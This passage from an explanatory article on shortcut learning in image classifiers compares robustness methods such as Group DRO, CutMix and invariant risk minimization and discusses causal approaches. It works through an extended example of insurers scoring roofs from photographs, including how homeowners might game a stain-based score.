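| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Training students with a teacher reduced the gap the most in every column. A network that missed every case would also have no gap, but Boland and colleagues report that the students usually had the best AUC too. The method worked even when the shortcut matched the label perfectly, which leaves Group DRO with no exceptions to learn from.

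Group DRO may look worse here than it would in a larger study. The smallest groups probably had only a few dozen images, and the researchers used its recommended settings without tuning them. The teacher also benefited from clean data, which were easy to obtain because the shortcut was artificial. A hospital would have to find X-rays free of a shortcut it might not know about.

### When one shortcut replaces another

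CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, considerably reduced reliance on the squares, although it used no information about them. In a different experiment, it made a network rely much more on backgrounds.

Li and colleagues ran that experiment on UrbanCars, a set of pictures with a car in the middle, a city or country background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside the car. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost, compared with its score on the training mix, when the background, the object, or both did not match the car.

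| Method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, labels for both cues | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

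With labels for only the background, models trained with Group DRO relied less on the background and more than twice as much on the object. With labels for only the object, the reverse happened. This would be expected if models learn the next easiest cue when the easiest stops working. When both cues were wrong, correcting one still reduced the loss from about 69 points to about 55. But a developer who checked only the corrected cue would think the problem was nearly solved.

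The Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and combines the layers' answers accordingly. Whoever trains it must know what kinds of shortcut exist but doesn't need labels for each picture. The method did well partly because the test changed the same two cues that the team had edited in training, and a third cue could still mislead the network.

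### When nobody has labeled the groups

Most collections have no record of stains, drains or backgrounds, so some methods try to infer the groups from a model's early mistakes. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains again. If the first network had learned exactly the stain rule, its mistakes would be the 120 mismatched roofs, so the method would find them without stain labels.

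Emphasizing the examples a network gets wrong early in training works poorly when there are several cues. On UrbanCars, the network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, and about equally on the background and the object after two. When the method used mistakes from the first pass, the drop in accuracy from a wrong background shrank from 15.3 points to 8.1, but the drop from a wrong object grew from 11.2 to 13.3. When it used mistakes from the second pass, the drops were 23.3 points for a wrong background and 5.3 for a wrong object. Mislabeled roofs would also count as mistakes, so the method could emphasize the worst labels in the collection.

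Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings. Li and colleagues used labeled validation images to decide when to stop training, and the researchers who used a sparse autoencoder to search for chest drains needed drain labels to tune their penalty. A developer without such labels may get worse results than the published ones.

Some methods also need data from the place where the model will be used. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes using unlabeled slides from the target hospital to align a model's features across hospitals. Phuntsho and colleagues report larger gains at hospitals that supplied such slides than at hospitals that supplied no data. The result is useful to a hospital installing a model, but a vendor can't present it as evidence about every other hospital.

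### When the proxy carries real evidence

A method that removes a proxy may also remove evidence about the condition. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, for example, its average slide reflects those cancers as well as its scanner, so subtracting that average removes some evidence of the cancer along with the scanner's effects. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that demographic and hospital information can be linked to real differences in disease severity, so greater invariance to it is not automatically safer.

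Le and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the network connections that seemed to encode the colored patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Since those images had no patch, the connections must also have helped the network recognize cancer.

Sometimes there is no shortcut to remove. In *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for kidney damage caused by lupus. A network could easily identify which dye a laboratory had used, so the dye was an obvious candidate for a shortcut. But when they trained networks to encode the dye more or less strongly, the networks' accuracy in classifying the damage hardly changed. Strong penalties against the dye mainly made the networks less certain. Testing for reliance first would let a developer avoid this loss of certainty.

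### Matching the method to what is known

Rebalancing is a good first method to try when the developer knows the proxy and has labels and exceptions, because it takes little compute and performed nearly as well as the best methods in several of these tests. The other methods are more useful when some of that information is missing.

| What the developer has | Method to try |
|---|---|
| Control over how people take the pictures | Random assignment of camera, place and background, or repeated pictures of the same object |
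| Proxy labels for all pictures, with exceptions in every group | Rebalancing, then Group DRO or distance correlation with rebalancing |
| A finished model and a small balanced set | Last-layer retraining |
| A proxy with its own place in the image | A gradient penalty, or edited pictures |
| Several known kinds of proxy, but no labels | Edited pictures for each kind, with separate last layers |
| A small collection without the proxy | A specialist teacher |
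| Only the source of each picture | Alignment between sources, or invariant risk minimization, which seeks features that predict equally well in every source |
| No idea what the proxy is | Testing first, then more varied data |

An insurer with the home region's 1,000 roofs could label the stains in a few hours and rebalance the training data. The weak point would be having only 40 failing roofs without stains. Finding another 200 would probably help more than a more sophisticated loss function, but someone would have to press on the shingles to identify them.

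## Can a model learn causes instead of appearances?

Most of these training methods need someone to identify the proxy. A more ambitious idea is to build models around causes, on the theory that causal relationships will hold where correlations fail.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. A simple one for roofs has four arrows. Age leads to unsealed shingles, age and humidity each lead to stains, and unsealed shingles lead to wind loss. (A full graph would need many more, for things like workmanship, shade and storms.)

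The graph has no arrow between stains and unsealed shingles. If it is right, stains help predict failure only because both are more common on older roofs, so stains shouldn't help predict failure among roofs of the same age. In an invented example, an inland region and a humid coastal region each have 1,000 newer roofs, with 5% failing, and 1,000 older roofs, with 35% failing. Inland, 10% of newer roofs and 50% of older roofs have stains. On the coast, 80% of newer roofs and 90% of older roofs do. Within each age group, stained and clean roofs fail equally often.

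| Share of roofs failing | Inland | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| All stained roofs | 30% | 21% |
| All clean roofs | 16% | 15% |
| Older roofs, stained or clean | 35% | 35% |
| Newer roofs, stained or clean | 5% | 5% |

Stains predict failure much less well on the coast, while age predicts it equally well in both regions. Someone could check the graph by pressing on the shingles of stained and clean roofs of the same age. If the shingles on the stained roofs were looser, the graph would be missing something, such as another shared cause.

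### Working back from effects

A leaf lesion is more closely connected to infection than a stain is to a loose shingle, because the infection causes the lesion. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call prediction *anticausal* when a model infers a cause from its effect. In their example of handwriting recognition, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page, and the model infers the intention from the marks.

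Most diagnosis from images is anticausal, meaning it infers a condition from its effects, so "use only causes" is the wrong rule for it. A plant disease model that followed this rule would have to ignore lesions and rely on conditions such as wet leaves and crowded planting. It could estimate the risk of infection, but it couldn't tell an infected leaf from a healthy one growing beside it.

Effects do have a weakness as evidence, which is that their meaning depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 90% of infected leaves and 5% of healthy ones have lesions. The chance that a leaf with a lesion is infected is

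(share infected × 0.90) / (share infected × 0.90 + share healthy × 0.05)

In an outbreak where half the leaves are infected, a leaf with lesions has a 95% chance of being infected. Early in the season, when 2% of leaves are infected, the chance is 27%. The fungus produces lesions in the same way both times. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process linking a cause to its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. If that holds, a developer who knows the new infection rate can correct the model without collecting new pictures.

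The stain rule did not work in the original humid region because the link between condition and visible sign had changed. Knowing the failure rate there would not have helped, since it was the same as at home.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) sketches a causal graph for skin cancer with two groups of causes and two of symptoms. One group of symptoms looks different in populations with different skin tones, while the other may not. A model that used only the causes would be unaffected by this difference, but adding the symptoms that stay the same could make it more accurate and just as stable.

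The direction of cause and effect also influences whether unlabeled pictures are useful. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, they can help with anticausal prediction, which infers causes from effects, since pictures of infected and healthy leaves may form separate groups before anyone labels them. When a model predicts effects from causes, extra unlabeled examples of the causes should add nothing.

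### Stability as a stand-in for causation

Nobody can draw a causal graph of the pixels in a photograph, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed looking for relationships that stay the same across *environments*, meaning sets of data from different places, times or conditions. In its example, green pasture appears in 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another. A model should discard the link between cows and grass because it varies, and keep the link between cows and their shape, which should hold in both countries. Developers usually shuffle their pictures together, which destroys the information about what varies between environments.

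Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version minimizes

sum over environments of (average loss + λ × slope²)

The slope measures how fast the loss in an environment would change with multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly different from 1. The penalty is zero if no such rescaling would lower the loss in any environment. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

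Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits colored red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time on average. The color matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
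|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came fairly close to matching the model trained without color, even though nobody had specified that color was the problem. But this was a favorable case, with one artificial cue whose strength clearly varied.

The penalty can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a model sees only stains and trains on the original home and humid regions together. It would give stained roofs a 36% chance of failing and clean ones 7%. The true figures are 67% and 5% at home, and 25% and 11% in the humid region, so the link between stains and failure is unstable. But no single rescaling can correct the errors on both stained and clean roofs, and the errors' effects on the slope nearly cancel, leaving it at about 0.004 in each region. The penalty squares this slope, giving less than 0.00002,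 so λ would have to be in the thousands for the penalty to matter much. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified test may give some unstable models no penalty.

A strict version of the principle could make the opposite mistake and reject good evidence. Suppose photographs show lifted edges on 80% of failing roofs and 20% of sound ones everywhere. Where 20% of roofs are failing, half of those with lifted edges are failing. Where 10% are failing, that share drops to 31%. Lifted edges would therefore count as unstable, even though the damage causes them. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definitions, only the direct causes of a condition give a predictor that holds across every allowed change.

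How people make the labels also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, so the relationship between the two may be the same everywhere. When the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes both the image and the test result, and the relationship between image and label is more likely to vary. A label proxy can therefore make a model look unusually stable, as when the labeler marked every stained roof as failing.

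### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds. They studied a mathematical model in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and others don't, and they assumed unlimited data from each environment. When the features combine linearly, IRM finds the stable ones if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise it relies partly on unstable features. If hospitals differed in ten independent ways, such as scanner, markers and patient position, data from ten hospitals would not be enough. A model using only unstable features could then score better on the training hospitals than the best model using only stable ones.

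Their result for nonlinear models, which include practical neural networks, is more worrying. They prove that a model can have a near-zero IRM penalty and behave like the stable model in training, yet act like an ordinarily trained one when the new environment differs enough. If the unstable links reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it, but a low penalty is still no guarantee that a model is safe to use elsewhere.

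Comparisons on less artificial data were also discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test system with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best published methods on all seven datasets. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. For example, a developer using IRM has no pictures from the unseen hospital to tune λ on.

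These comparisons may not test what IRM is for. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark can reveal the benefit of causal features only if the misleading link reverses or becomes much weaker in the test data. If cows still mostly stand on grass in the new country, a model that uses the grass will still be more accurate than one that ignores it. That makes DomainBed weaker evidence against the theory, but a developer who expects only mild changes still has little reason to use IRM.

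### Changes that should make no difference

*Counterfactual invariance*, a more specific goal, requires a model's answer to stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of the image changes. This turns the editing tests for shortcuts into a training objective. Developers rarely have a second picture of the same roof without its stain, so they penalize the model for violating statistical conditions that a counterfactually invariant model would meet.

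Choosing the penalty requires causal knowledge. When a roof's condition causes the visible evidence, the penalty should compare how often the model flags stained and clean roofs that are in the same condition. A perfect model flags every failing roof and no sound ones, stained or clean, so it incurs no penalty. It would incur one if the penalty compared all stained roofs with all clean ones. In the home region, 160 of 240 stained roofs are failing, compared with 40 of 760 clean ones, so a perfect model would flag 67% of the first group and 5% of the second. Problems in which the features cause the label can need a different penalty.

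Passing the statistical test doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. A model could treat stains as a bad sign on pale roofs and a good sign on dark ones, and the two errors could cancel in the averages.

### Do causes transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the general idea on 16 prediction tasks, using tables of information about people instead of images so they could choose causes by hand. For diabetes, they used published research to classify education and past smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

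Models that used all the available information did best in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new populations. This is partly because they had more information to use. In two hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features qualified as clear causes. In seven tasks, the models that used only causes did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

A fairer measure of stability is how much accuracy a model loses in a new population, but models trained only on causes had no advantage there either. They lost less accuracy in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, again because the model gave the most common answer. Adding effects of the condition to the causes improved accuracy on new populations in all five tasks that had such features. IRM and four other causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on causes and arguable causes.

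Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that Nastl and Hardt's test did not meet the theory's conditions. They examined three of the datasets and found that many of the supposed causes were among the features whose links with the outcome changed most between populations, while the links of many other features hardly changed. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some causes, or hidden factors were influencing the links.

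This defends the theory but doesn't help much in practice. Nastl and Hardt consulted research and a medical practitioner to classify features, and a company would probably do no better. Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which models that used only the cause did better when the effect of the other features reversed. But in their formula, those other features also help produce the outcome, so the simulation shows the danger of unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

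*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the problem to hidden confounders that vary between populations. It argues that a model then needs to learn relationships specific to each environment, and that features that stand in for the confounder can help. A later presentation of this work, *When Shifts Happen*, by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, uses Nastl and Hardt's grouping of features to compare methods.

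| Method | Familiar data, all features | New data, causes only | New data, arguable causes added | New data, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

With all features, IRM lost 6 points of accuracy on new data, compared with 8 for the trees and 10 for the plain network. But IRM started out much less accurate, so it still had the lowest accuracy on new data. The plain network did slightly better without the features that were not even arguably causes, so using every feature is not always best.

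For roofs, the hidden confounder is probably age. A model that receives installation records, or can estimate age from the style of the house, may rely less on stains. Accounting for age is better than simply removing stains as a proxy, provided that the records are accurate.

A small amount of labeled data from the new place can also help. Kostin and colleagues studied how to choose between models built on different sets of possibly stable features. For linear models, they prove that the number of labeled examples needed grows in proportion to

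1 / (difference in error between the models)

If the difference is half as large, choosing a model takes about twice as many examples, and no method can reliably do it with many fewer. Simply picking the model with the lowest error on the examples may take four times as many for the same halving. So causal knowledge is most useful when the new place differs a lot, because the candidates then perform very differently. An insurer entering a humid state might need to check relatively few roofs by hand to learn that a stain-based model no longer works.

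### Washing the roof

An *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system, can separate a sign from the condition more directly than correlations can. Gentle washing removes a roof's stains without affecting the seal. Gluing down loose shingles restores the seal but leaves the stains, and replacing the shingles changes both.

| Action | Stains | Seal | Score based on stains | Score based on the seal |
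|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the roof | Gone | Unchanged | Improves | Unchanged |
| Glue down loose shingles | Unchanged | Restored | Unchanged | Improves |
| Replace the shingles | Gone | Restored | Improves | Improves |

Unlike replacing a roof, washing it can show which kind of score an insurer is using. Gluing down the shingles is a useful test only if it changes something visible in the image. If the shingles lay flat before and after, even an ideal image model would produce the same score both times.

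Owners may also make such changes because of the score. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that a model based on symptoms relies on the assumption that nobody will intervene on them. That assumption is less safe when owners can save money by making a roof look clean.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement. They assume that people choose the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting its cost, and they compare the true condition before and after:

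improvement = average condition after people respond − average condition before

If the result is positive, the scoring rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Suppose a better score is worth $2,000 to an owner, washing the roof costs $400, and gluing down the loose shingles costs $1,500. If the score is based on stains, washing gains the owner $1,600 and gluing loses $1,500, so the owner washes the roof and the shingles stay loose. If the insurer instead scores roofs by pressing on the shingles, gluing gains the owner $500 and washing loses $400.

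A score based on a poor sign can still lead to improvement if the cheapest way to change the sign is to change its cause. An insurer that requires new shingles and won't accept washing will get better-sealed roofs, though some owners will pay to replace roofs that were sound. To predict the result, the insurer needs to know what each action does to the roof and what it costs.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing scores that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes, because any general method for designing such scores could also reveal which features cause the outcome. An insurer therefore can't create good incentives just by fitting a model to past claims. It may still be able to design a good score for roofs, since roofers already know that washing doesn't restore a seal.

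Gaming isn't necessarily dishonest. Miller and colleagues note that the label "gaming" usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. In the original home region, if only the 80 owners of sound, stained roofs washed them, the stain rule's accuracy would rise from 88% to 96%. If the owners of the 160 failing, stained roofs washed theirs too, the rule would classify every roof as sound, including all the failing ones, and its accuracy would fall to 80%.

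### When the photograph lacks the answer

Causal knowledge can't recover a difference that the camera didn't record. If 30% of roofs that look identical are failing, the Bayes error on those roofs is still 30%.

Other records may help even when they don't lower the error rate. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 such roofs and learns that half are newer, with 10% failing, and half are older, with 50% failing. The best yes-or-no answers are still wrong about 300 roofs, 50 of them newer and 250 older. But inspecting only the older half would find 250 of the 300 failing roofs.

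A different sensor can lower the error rate if loose shingles change something it measures, but a sharper photograph of the same flat surface would not. The table compares the options for the 1,000 roofs, assuming the sensor detects 80% of failing roofs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and inspectors are always right.

| Approach | Failing roofs missed | Sound roofs wrongly flagged | Inspections |
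|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only, call every roof sound | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor only | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Sensor, then inspect flagged roofs | 60 | 0 | 310 |
| Inspect every roof | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Combining the sensor with inspections removes the false alarms and avoids more than two-thirds of the visits, but it still misses 60 failing roofs. A real sensor might do much worse, as the infrared surveys of the Interstate 81 bridge did, so someone has to check it against direct tests.

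If an inspection costs $200 and missing a failing roof costs $5,000, inspecting is worthwhile for any roof with more than a 4% chance of failing. The image model can show which groups of similar-looking roofs are risky enough to inspect, even though it can't identify the failing roofs within each group.

A model can also decline to judge. Imagine another 1,000 roofs, of which 700 have clear evidence in the photograph and 300 look alike. If the model is wrong about 2% of the clear cases and 30% of the others, it makes 104 errors when it judges them all. If it declines to judge those 300, it makes 14 errors, or 2% of the roofs it judges.

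Declining to answer works only if the model can identify unclear cases, and a shortcut, such as the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, can make it confident when it should decline. Someone must also still decide the cases it declines. An insurer, for example, has to renew the policy or refuse, and regulators such as Connecticut's suggest a physical inspection when the photograph is inconclusive.
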